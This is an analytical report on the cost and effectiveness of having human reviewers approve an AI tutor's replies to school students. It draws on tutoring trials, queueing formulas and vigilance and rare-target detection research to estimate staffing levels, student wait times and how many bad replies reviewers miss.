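Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026, with 1,525 students at 10 UK schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Two groups of students get an AI tutor, and in one group the AI also has information about the student's past work. A human tutor again reviews every message. Under the plan in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the main outcome is a standardized math test, and tutors switch between groups by the day instead of within the hour, which should make it easier to measure how fast they work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but had apparently not published any by early December. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger trial of Eedi's AI tutoring, planned for the 2026–27 school year with about 5,900 students.

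Researchers have also tested AI tutors that write to students directly. *One Click Away* covers a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,763 students. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, but its students were much older than 13. However, *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) describes a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback.

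Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support claims about cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Trials like these can show whether students learn from an unsupervised AI tutor, but not how many bad replies a reviewer would have stopped. To measure that, researchers would need to give some students an AI tutor whose replies a person approves and others the same tutor without approval, and none of these trials appears to do so.

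### When the AI advises and the tutor writes

Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford researchers, reverses the roles by having a person run the conversation and ask the AI for help when needed. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested it with FEV Tutor, a company that tutors students by text chat. They randomly gave some of the company's tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district.

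A tutor who wants advice presses a button. The system sends the last ten messages, with names removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4, which suggests three replies that use different teaching strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. As with approval before sending, students see only what a person has chosen to send.

When tutors had access to the tool, students passed the short quiz at the end of a session 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without it. The gain was larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors, whose students passed 65 percent of the time with the tool and 56 percent without it. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on end-of-year math scores, but students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so most had little exposure to it. These tutors had less expertise than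 Eedi's and are probably closer to the people a large district could hire as reviewers. The results suggest that weaker tutors can use AI advice well, but not that they would catch the AI's mistakes.

Tutors used the tool in only about 29 percent of the sessions where they had it. They worked as usual in the rest, whereas Eedi's tutors had to review a draft at every turn. In an early pilot of the tool, tutors complained when suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive.

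Tutor CoPilot doesn't reduce the tutor's workload, because the tutor still has to follow the whole conversation and send every message. The tool is meant to improve those messages, not to let one tutor take on more students. Tutors with the tool averaged 194 minutes of sessions over the study and those without it 199, with about five sessions each, but FEV Tutor's matching system assigned the students, so these figures don't measure how fast tutors could work. At an estimated $20 per tutor per year, the tool seems inexpensive for a district that already has tutors. The example district, where students chat with a program and no tutor is present, would have to hire them first.

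## How many reviewers are needed and how long students would wait

How many reviewers a district would have to hire depends mostly on how much its students use the chatbot, which varies enormously between products. ChatGPT is at the high end. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), people in the US send it more than 460 million messages about classwork and homework in a peak week of the school year, and more than 180 million a week even in summer. Use climbs on Sunday evenings. The count covers all ages, and 18- to 21-year-olds send about 30 percent of the messages, so a good part of this is college work. ChatGPT normally sends one reply to each message, so it sends about 460 million replies about schoolwork in a peak week.

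### How much students use a school's chatbot

Students seem to use chatbots made for schools much less. In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low report on the two-year Khanmigo trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In 18 middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would practice math on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away, during remedial sessions scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in math over a school year, roughly the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

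Although the students had free access, time set aside and a teacher in the room, they averaged only 1.7 chats a week. Each chat contained about four student messages, or around 7 replies per student a week. Students who were still in the remedial program in the second year averaged 2.7 chats, or around 11 replies. The example district's 20 replies is therefore on the high side for a tutor of this kind, though the trial covered only one subject. Students used another AI tutor even less. LA School Report describes students who were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week with it but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

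The Tennessee students usually didn't ask for help when they got something wrong. They messaged Khanmigo in only 9,362 of the 56,362 exercise sessions with a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low point to habit and a reluctance to seek help. Another likely reason is that Khanmigo won't give students the answer, while ChatGPT usually will.

A company can change the number of conversations with a software update. Khan Academy has since redesigned its practice pages to start Khanmigo automatically. If a tutor began a conversation after every mistake, the 9,362 conversations would become 56,362, about six times as many. A district that had hired enough reviewers in June would then have far too few in September. The increase might be much smaller, since the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote after Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026.

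Reviewers' workload also depends on what students write. In Tennessee, 39.4 percent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24.2 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 12.6 percent were things like "idk". Only 14.5 percent contained a math question or a step of reasoning. A reviewer would spend much of the day on replies to one- or two-word messages. These messages are quick to read, but a reviewer can't judge a reply to "idk" without reading the question before it.

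### The workload formula

The number of reviewers follows from four quantities:

**reviewers = replies × share reviewed × seconds per reply ÷ productive seconds per reviewer**

If reviewers must approve every reply before it is sent, the share reviewed is 1. The role-play that followed the LearnLM trial gives an unrounded review time of 11.3 seconds per reply. If a reviewer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week reading, and the rest on breaks, training, meetings and writing up problems, that is 108,000 seconds of reading a week. The example district would then need 1,000,000 × 1 × 11.3 ÷ 108,000, or about 105 reviewers. The same calculation for the 460 million ChatGPT messages gives about 48,000 reviewers.

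Each of those reviewers would read about 9,600 replies a week, or 1,900 a day. Eedi's tutors could no longer cope at 11.3 seconds per reply, so the district would probably need more than 105 reviewers. If its students used the chatbot only as much as the Tennessee students did, it would need about 36 to 57.

Reading time matters just as much as volume:

| Seconds per reply | Reviewers for the example district | Reviewers for the US peak week |
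|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 21,300 |
| 11.3 | 105 | 48,100 |
| 30 | 278 | 127,800 |
| 60 | 556 | 255,600 |

An adult who reads about 240 words a minute can read 20 words in 5 seconds. That is enough time to read "What's 2x – 10x?" but not to think about it. Eedi's instructions kept LearnLM's messages to a single line. A careful reviewer would need closer to 60 seconds to check a three-paragraph explanation of photosynthesis or comments on an essay, and would have to read the essay too.

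A company that serves many districts would need far more reviewers than a single district. Khan Academy ran one product test on 1.35 million Khanmigo conversations over 12 days. If those conversations averaged four replies each, as in Tennessee, approving every reply would have taken about 330 full-time reviewers.

### Reading whole conversations

The 11.3-second figure applies to a tutor who stays with a conversation and remembers most of it. A reviewer who joins partway through has to read the earlier exchanges first, so approving the eighth reply means reading seven exchanges. If a different person approves each of the eight replies, together they read 28 earlier exchanges, counting repeats (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 7).

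If a reviewer spends 11.3 seconds reviewing each new reply and 5 seconds skimming each exchange before it, a conversation with eight replies takes 8 × 11.3 + 28 × 5, or about 230 seconds. That is 28.8 seconds per reply, so the district would need about 267 reviewers instead of 105. With four replies per conversation, each reply would take 18.8 seconds, and the district would need about 174 reviewers.

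Reviewing replies after the chatbot sends them avoids the repetition, because one person can read the finished conversation from start to end. At four replies each, the district has 250,000 conversations a week. Spending two minutes on each conversation would still take about 278 reviewers, the same number as spending 30 seconds on each reply. Two minutes seems reasonable for a conversation like the one about the jacket, in which the worst problem doesn't appear until the student's last message.

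### Compared with teachers and their pay

A staff of 105 reviewers is large for a chatbot but not absurd for a district of this size. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, publishes state school statistics. Its *Rankings of the States 2025 and Estimates of School Statistics 2026* (2026) lists about 48.8 million public school students and 3.2 million teachers, or about 15 students per teacher. At that ratio, the example district has around 3,300 teachers, so 105 reviewers would equal 3 percent of its teaching staff. If each reply took 60 seconds to review, the district would need reviewers equal to 17 percent of its teaching staff.

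If the teachers did the reviewing, each would spend just under an hour a week on it at 11.3 seconds per reply, or about two and a half hours at 30 seconds. Even an hour a week would be harder to manage than it sounds, because the work would come a few seconds at a time, whenever a student somewhere was writing.

The median high school teacher earned $72,040 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that wage, 105 reviewers would cost about $7.6 million a year, or $151 per student. Tutors earn less, with a median of $40,090 in May 2024, the bureau's latest figure for them. At the tutor wage, the reviewers would cost $4.2 million a year, or $84 per student. Neither estimate includes benefits, supervisors or software.

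Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo program at roughly $15 per student per year, so approving every reply would cost about six to ten times as much as the program. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student, so the chatbot and its reviewers together would still be cheap by comparison. This argument for approval is weaker at 60 seconds per reply, when the reviewers alone would cost between $446 and $801 per student.

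### Why students would have to wait

All these figures are calculated as if the week's replies were a single backlog that reviewers could work through at a steady pace. But if reviewers must approve each reply before it is sent, a student is waiting for each one, and messages arrive unevenly. Even with enough reviewers on average, several students may write at once, and some then have to wait for a reviewer to become free.

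Suppose 30 students are chatting and each needs one reply a minute. At 11.3 seconds per reply, reviewers must do 30 × 11.3 = 339 seconds of reading every minute, which keeps 5.65 reviewers busy on average. Five reviewers would fall further and further behind, and six could barely keep up. The six reviewers' utilization, the share of their time on duty that they spend reviewing, would be 5.65 ÷ 6, or 94 percent.

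The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long people wait in such a system, for telephone exchanges, in the early twentieth century. Call centers still use the result, now called the Erlang C formula. If *a* is the average number of busy reviewers (5.65 here) and *c* is the number on duty, the chance that a reply has to wait before anyone starts reading it is:

$$P = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

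The average wait, including replies that don't wait, is *P* × *s* ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *s* is the average review time. With six reviewers, the top of the fraction for *P* is 774.5 and the sum in the bottom is 143.1, so *P* is 774.5 ÷ (774.5 + 143.1), or 0.844. The average wait is then 0.844 × 11.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 27 seconds.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilization | Replies that wait | Average wait before review starts | Average wait including the review |
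|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 84% | 27 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 50% | 4.2 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 71% | 28% | 1.3 seconds | 13 seconds |

Adding a seventh reviewer removes most of the wait. Adding an eighth removes most of what is left, but the district then pays eight people who have nothing to read for nearly a third of their time. These wait times don't include the time the AI takes to write its draft.

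With six reviewers, the average wait would be 27 seconds, but about 13 percent of replies would wait more than a minute before anyone opened them. When reviewers are this busy, small changes in reading speed greatly affect the wait. If they took 11 seconds per reply instead of 11.3, the average wait would fall to 17 seconds. If they took 12 seconds, they would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

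Erlang's formula assumes that messages arrive independently and at the same average rate however long the queue gets. This is a fair approximation on a busy evening, when new students log on whether or not others have finished. The formula overestimates waits for a single class, because a student who is waiting for a reply usually doesn't send another message. In a class of 30 where each student takes about 49 seconds to read a reply and write back, six reviewers keep students waiting only about 4 seconds on average, and the class gets 28 replies a minute instead of 30. But a class that starts an exercise all at once sends its messages in clumps, which makes waits longer.

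Either way, the class needs at least six adults. A school with six available could instead assign each of them five students and not use the chatbot.

### Peaks and small schools

A district also has to staff for its busiest hours. The Sunday evening rise that OpenAI reported suggests when some of these would come, though OpenAI doesn't give hourly numbers for schoolchildren. If 3 percent of the example district's weekly replies arrived in one hour on Sunday evening, about five times the hourly average, those 30,000 replies would keep 94 reviewers busy. Nearly the whole staff of 105 would have to work that hour, and most would have little to do if they were still on duty at midnight.

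The 30 productive hours in the workload formula are hours spent reading, so any time reviewers spend waiting for messages raises the number the district has to hire. If they spent 30 hours a week at their screens but were busy for only 71 percent of that time, as the eight reviewers were, the district would need about 148 people instead of 105. It could reduce this number with part-time evening shifts, if it could find qualified people willing to work two hours on a Sunday.

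Reviewing is harder to staff at small schools. If 500 students each get 20 replies a week, that makes 10,000 replies, which take about 31 hours to read. By the workload formula, one reviewer is enough. But somebody has to be on duty whenever the chatbot is available, and covering 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day takes 98 hours a week, or more than three people. Whenever a class of 30 used the chatbot together, the one person on duty would still have enough work for nearly six.

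Schools could shorten the wait by sharing reviewers, since one school may be quiet when another is busy. If 100 reviewers were busy 94 percent of the time, like the six, they would start reading the average reply after about 0.9 seconds instead of 27, because the group would finish about nine replies a second. A large company's reviewers could therefore spend less time idle than any single school's.

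But a reviewer in a large shared group probably doesn't know the student. A teacher might know that the girl in the invented conversation swims, that she has lost weight since September, and that she has mentioned her mom's boyfriend before. A contractor two states away would see only her name, or perhaps just a number. If each reply goes to the next free reviewer, that person also has to read the conversation so far, which could easily take more time than sharing saves. In the earlier example, this extra reading raised the number of reviewers the district needed from 105 to 267.

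A sensible compromise is to assign each conversation to one reviewer. The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* worked this way, with one of the tutors on call taking each session. The reviewer then knows what the student said earlier in the session, though not necessarily in previous ones. However, the student's later messages have to wait for that tutor, even if another is free.

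### How much a wait matters

The best evidence on waiting comes from tests on real students at Khan Academy, where students and teachers had complained in interviews that Khanmigo was too slow. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the team sped it up. A separate program checks the math before Khanmigo answers. In one test, the team told this program to keep its notes short, which cut the median time to a full reply by 32.7 percent. Students then had 4.65 percent more turns per conversation, give or take 3 points. In another test, the team ran the math check only in math courses, which cut the time by about 6 percent and raised the number of turns by 2.6 percent, with an uncertainty nearly as large as the effect.

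So students respond to speed, but not by much. Khan Academy says the shorter notes saved three seconds on average, which implies that a full reply had taken roughly nine. Approval by eight reviewers would add about 13 seconds to the AI's own response time, and approval by six would add 39. Those delays are far longer than the time Khan Academy saved, so we can't safely assume that the effect stays proportional. More turns also don't necessarily mean more learning. Udeshi and colleagues report no significant change in whether students got the next problem right without help.

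*StudentBench* covers a wider range of delays. Typical reply times for its 12 AI tutors ran from 1.9 to 31.0 seconds, and students tended to send fewer messages per session to the slower tutors (a correlation of −0.81). In the math sessions, faster replies went with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. The researchers didn't find this chain in the verbal sessions, and they didn't vary the delay themselves, so something else about the slow tutors could explain part of the pattern. The slowest tutor's students also learned about as much as those of a much cheaper and faster one. All the students were adults recruited for paid sessions, and a 13-year-old at home is probably less patient.

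An experiment at New York University that did vary the delay seems to suggest the opposite. Washington Square News (2026) reports that Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people the same chatbot output at different speeds, and that participants rated the slower answers more useful and intelligent. According to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You*, participants also sent prompts at about the same rate whether the chatbot took two seconds or twenty.

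These findings conflict less than they appear to. People in an experiment have agreed to finish a task, so a pause matters little to them and may make the chatbot seem thoughtful. A student doing fractions can switch to another tab, which may be ChatGPT. Udeshi and colleagues write that Khan Academy's users put up with more delay than they would from a general chatbot because they understand that Khanmigo does extra work to check its replies. Students might be similarly patient, at least for a while, if their school told them a person was reading each message.

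A delay of 13 to 15 seconds therefore looks tolerable, though it would probably reduce engagement somewhat. Students in the LearnLM trial learned well with a tutor approving every draft, although they occasionally canceled a session before receiving the first message. These studies offer little evidence about what happens once the queue pushes waits past a minute. Students in class might put up with that if they had other problems to work on. At home, many would presumably stop using the chatbot, so they would not benefit from the careful review the district had paid for.

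### Cover at night

The girl in the invented conversation needs an adult to read her message about the car the same night, but a delay of a few minutes makes little difference. If she writes at 9:30 on a Friday evening and school staff next check the chat log at 8 a.m. on Monday, she waits more than 58 hours for an adult, even if the chatbot answers her in two seconds.

Approval before sending would deal with this well, as long as reviewers were on duty, because somebody would read her message within a minute or so. A district that can't staff the night could close the chatbot at 10 p.m. No unreviewed reply would then reach a student, but a student who wanted to talk at 11 would have nobody at the school to write to, and might use a chatbot the school doesn't know about.

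Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each person works 30 hours, that requires 5.6 people, not counting cover for vacations, sick days and breaks. At a tutor's median pay, this would cost about $225,000 a year. The example district would pay about $4.50 per student, but a school of 500 on its own would pay about $450 per student. The cost is probably higher, since night work usually pays more and a district would want people trained in child protection.

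Even at night, one person may not be able to approve every reply. If 1 percent of the district's weekly replies came between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., the reviewer would get about 200 an hour. The average reply would wait 20 seconds before the reviewer opened it, even though the reviewer would have nothing to read for more than a third of the shift. Unlike math hints, messages about danger can be reviewed first if the reviewer can identify them.

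A contractor who sees the message at 9:31 p.m. also needs to reach someone who can find out where the girl is and whether she is safe, and who knows not to call the boyfriend. The district could keep a counselor on call for this, which would cost much less than having another person on duty all night. The reviewer would also need the authority to call the police or child protection services directly, in case the counselor didn't answer.

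## Whether reviewers stay alert to rare errors

A reviewer who reads 1,900 replies a day, as in the example district, would see about 19 bad ones if 1 percent of replies were bad. To catch them, the reviewer has to keep paying attention through the other 1,881. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators hunting for submarines missed more and more signals the longer they kept watch.

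### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to look into the problem. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white dial, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes. That is 1 percent of the steps, the same prevalence as in the example district.

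Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Later studies with many other tasks usually found that the fall ended within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it came in the first 15. If the example district's reviewers went from catching 80 percent of bad replies to catching 72 percent, a drop of one tenth, and stayed there, they would miss about 800 more bad replies a week.

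People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. In another version of the test, watchers waited for a telephone call that came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. But when Mackworth told people to be on high alert at a certain point and to expect more signals, it made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) therefore attribute the benefit of the call to the interruption. If a supervisor emails reviewers to remind them to concentrate, the wording probably won't help much.

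### Poorer judgment or a stricter threshold

A reviewer can miss a bad reply because it looks fine, or because it looks slightly wrong but not bad enough to mark. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose we could measure how bad each reply seems to the reviewer. Sound replies average 0 and bad ones average 2.7, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′*. The curves overlap, so some sound replies seem worse than some bad ones. The reviewer needs a threshold, called the criterion, and marks every reply above it. With a threshold of 1.85, half a point above the midpoint between the averages, the reviewer catches 8 of the 10 bad replies and raises 32 false alarms, as in the earlier table of 1,000 replies.

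| Reviewer | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold above the midpoint | Bad replies caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2.7 | 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| With a stricter threshold | 2.7 | 1.35 | 5 | 3 |
| With lower sensitivity | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 157 |

In the second row, the reviewer can tell sound replies from bad ones as well as before but has raised the threshold to 2.7, the average for bad replies. Half of the bad replies now fall below it, and only about 0.35 percent of sound ones exceed it. In the third row, sound and bad replies look more alike to the reviewer. The threshold is again the average for bad replies, but about 16 percent of sound ones exceed it.

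Both reviewers miss half the bad replies, but one marks 8 replies in all and the other marks 162, so a manager could tell them apart by counting the replies each one marks. The first reviewer could catch more bad replies by marking doubtful cases too. For the second, marking doubtful cases would only add to the 157 false alarms, so that reviewer needs a rest or an easier task.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that if a reviewer rarely raised false alarms to begin with, the number can't fall much further, so counting marks can't distinguish a stricter threshold from lower sensitivity. Most vigilance experiments produce very few false alarms, which helps explain why psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decrement.

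### More than sixty years of argument

In 1963, researchers began to disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock whose hand sometimes paused, found that watchers lost sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman seemed to have reconciled the two findings. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, about one every 2.5 seconds or faster, and people had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions, including many with slow events.

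Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that much of this loss was an illusion caused by too few false alarms. They showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, they mixed in creatures without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the targets and these near misses showed that people's thresholds for responding got stricter over time but their sensitivity didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create an apparent loss of sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

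Recent work has added a third cause, the lapse, in which a person briefly stops paying attention and misses even an obvious signal. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial on a collection of new studies, cites a 2026 paper in which McCarley and colleagues found changes over time in thresholds, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity.

At 11.3 seconds per reply, a reviewer sees about five replies a minute, far fewer than in the fast tasks where Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity. Stricter thresholds for flagging a reply and lapses in attention therefore seem to be bigger risks. Thresholds are probably easier to fix, because a reviewer who has doubts about a reply can learn to act on them. During a lapse, a reviewer isn't taking in the words, so they will pass both the $56 and the message about the car.

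Psychologists also disagree about why this happens. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe a theory that watching uses up a limited mental resource, which fits studies in which harder tasks produced larger declines. The rival underload theory is that the work is so dull that people withdraw from it and their minds wander. This fits studies in which people did better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging. A third theory is that people keep the same resources throughout but gradually lose control over where they direct them. A fourth is that people weigh the task, mostly without noticing, against whatever else they could be thinking about.

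These theories suggest different working conditions. If reviewers run out of a mental resource, they need shorter shifts. If they are bored, shortening the shift helps less than giving them something to do, such as rewriting replies. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence, but studies in their collection found that greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. This finding is hard to explain if the only problem is a depleted resource. It also gives some support to using teachers who care how the students are doing as reviewers.

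### Why rested reviewers also miss rare errors

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and this prevalence effect doesn't depend on tiredness. In the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target in the same session. With the overall number of targets held constant, they were more likely to miss whichever kind was rarer, whereas general tiredness would have affected both.

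In the best-known demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one and about 30 percent when only 1 bag in 100 did. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe this as a fourfold rise in misses.

Experts miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30 percent of cancers when the images were mixed into their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12 percent when the same cancers appeared in a set with many other cancers. The cancers were no harder to see in the clinic, so their rarity there seems to explain much of the difference.

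Drivers also miss more hazards when hazards are rarer. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashboard clips lasting a third of a second. Drivers missed 18.2 percent of hazards when half the clips had one and 39.7 percent when 4 percent did. In a later experiment, they missed 36.6 percent when 10 percent of clips had a hazard and 56.9 percent when 1 percent did. Their ability to tell hazards from safe scenes hardly changed, and in the first experiment false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent as hazards became rarer, so the drivers had become stricter about what they would call a hazard. If the example district's reviewers missed 56.9 percent of bad replies, about 5,700 a week would get through, compared with 2,000 in the original example, although reviewers would have much longer than a third of a second to judge each reply.

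Whether reviewers catch an error depends on how rare that kind of error is. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied people playing a game in which they search for illegal items in airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reviewers of a chatbot would probably be best at spotting errors they see every day, such as wrong sums and given-away answers, and worst at spotting a rare disclosure like the girl's.

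The five known factual errors in the LearnLM trial made up 0.14 percent of drafts. At 11.3 seconds per draft, a tutor would see one about every two and a quarter hours. Tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, which may have kept them from getting bored. But making other kinds of edits, such as deleting emojis, may not have helped them notice wrong facts. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people who were looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. However, a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

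### Why seven reviewers can do worse than one

Having several people read each reply and going with the majority might not reduce these misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested majority voting with data from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10 percent of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and majority votes of seven missed even more.

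To see why, let *p* be the chance that one reviewer recognizes a bad reply. A majority of three gets it right if all three do, which has a probability of *p*³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The total is:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is larger than *p* when *p* is above one half and smaller when *p* is below it. Voting strengthens whichever way the group already leans, and the effect grows with more reviewers. The table gives miss rates for reviewers who are equally good and make their mistakes independently.

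| One reviewer misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

A district could instead act on a reply if any one of seven reviewers marked it. If each reviewer independently missed 51.1 percent of bad replies, all seven would miss a given bad reply less than 1 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly marked 3.2 percent of sound replies, together they would mark about 20 percent of sound replies, or roughly 200,000 a week in the example district.

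Real reviewers don't make their mistakes independently, either. Chen and Howe cite a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. People who know that errors are rare are all likely to leave the same doubtful cases unflagged. Double reading can still help where each reader catches well over half the errors, as the mammographers did, but it requires twice the staff.

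### Asking how sure reviewers are

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants sorted blood cells, a fifth of which were blasts. A third of the images were practice items with known answers. Participants got feedback on these items, which also decided the prizes. The practice items were one-fifth blasts for some people, like the other images, and half blasts for others. Some people answered yes or no, and others moved a slider to show how likely a cell was to be a blast.

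People who got balanced practice items missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though blasts were no more common among the images that counted. A manager may therefore be able to make reviewers more willing to flag errors just by changing what they practice on.

The sliders helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. With the unbalanced practice items, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of blasts, while averaged slider ratings missed considerably fewer. Someone who thinks a cell is 40 percent likely to be a blast has to vote no, but an average includes the 40 percent.

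The averages were still too low. For example, among cells that one set of ratings put at roughly 35 percent, about 75 percent were blasts. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that turns a rating *p* into a new one, *f*:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The researchers chose α and β to fit the practice items, where they knew the answers. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1.72, a rating of 35 percent becomes 75 percent, but a rating of 10 percent becomes only 38 percent and still counts as "no". Recalibration can therefore recover many misses without adding many false alarms. After the researchers adjusted each person's ratings and then the group's averages, the group missed only about 9 percent of blasts, with false alarms at about 3 percent. Adjusting only the individuals' ratings raised misses to nearly 60 percent in the unbalanced condition.

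These are large gains, but the method needs replies with known answers and several readers for each new reply. With nine readers per reply, the example district would need about 940 reviewers instead of 105. The method suits a sampling audit much better, since nine specialists could rate a few hundred replies in a day or two. For approval before sending, an option that needs fewer reviewers might be an "unsure" button that sends a reply to a second person, so the first doesn't have to choose between approving it and rewriting it. The prevalence in the experiment was 20 percent, and nobody knows whether the correction would work as well at 1 percent.

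### Breaks and planted errors

Mackworth's results suggest rotating reviewers between half an hour of reading and half an hour of something else. A 40-hour week would then contain 20 hours of reading instead of 30, so the example district would need about 157 reviewers. Reviewers who are also tutors could spend the other hours tutoring. Shorter breaks might also be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. With those breaks, the district would need about 115 reviewers instead of 105.

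Rest does little to reduce the prevalence effect, because a rested reviewer still expects most replies to be fine. Warnings don't seem to help either. Kosovicheva and colleagues told some drivers about the effect and gave them the slogan "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it", but found no significant difference. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list other methods that failed, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

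Some misses are slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which is a good reason to give reviewers an undo button. Correction helps less in harder tasks. Drivers who could change their answers still missed 34.1 percent of rare hazards, compared with 18 percent of common ones. Paying reviewers more for catching rare errors might help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when these earned a larger reward than common ones, although prevalence affected detection more than reward did.

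The most promising remedy is to plant errors. Airports in many countries already do this with software that projects images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have found a fake. A school could add bad drafts to the review queue and stop them before they reached a student. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary trials had a T. When the researchers added 50 trials that always had a T and were followed by feedback, students found a significantly larger share of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant increase in false alarms.

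When students had to look for both T and O, however, the planted items mainly helped them find whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Planted arithmetic mistakes would therefore probably make reviewers better at catching arithmetic mistakes but do little to help them catch disclosures. A district would have to plant disclosures too, in many forms, since children describe danger in different ways. It would also need planted disclosures to measure reviewers, because their scores on arithmetic mistakes wouldn't show how many disclosures they miss.

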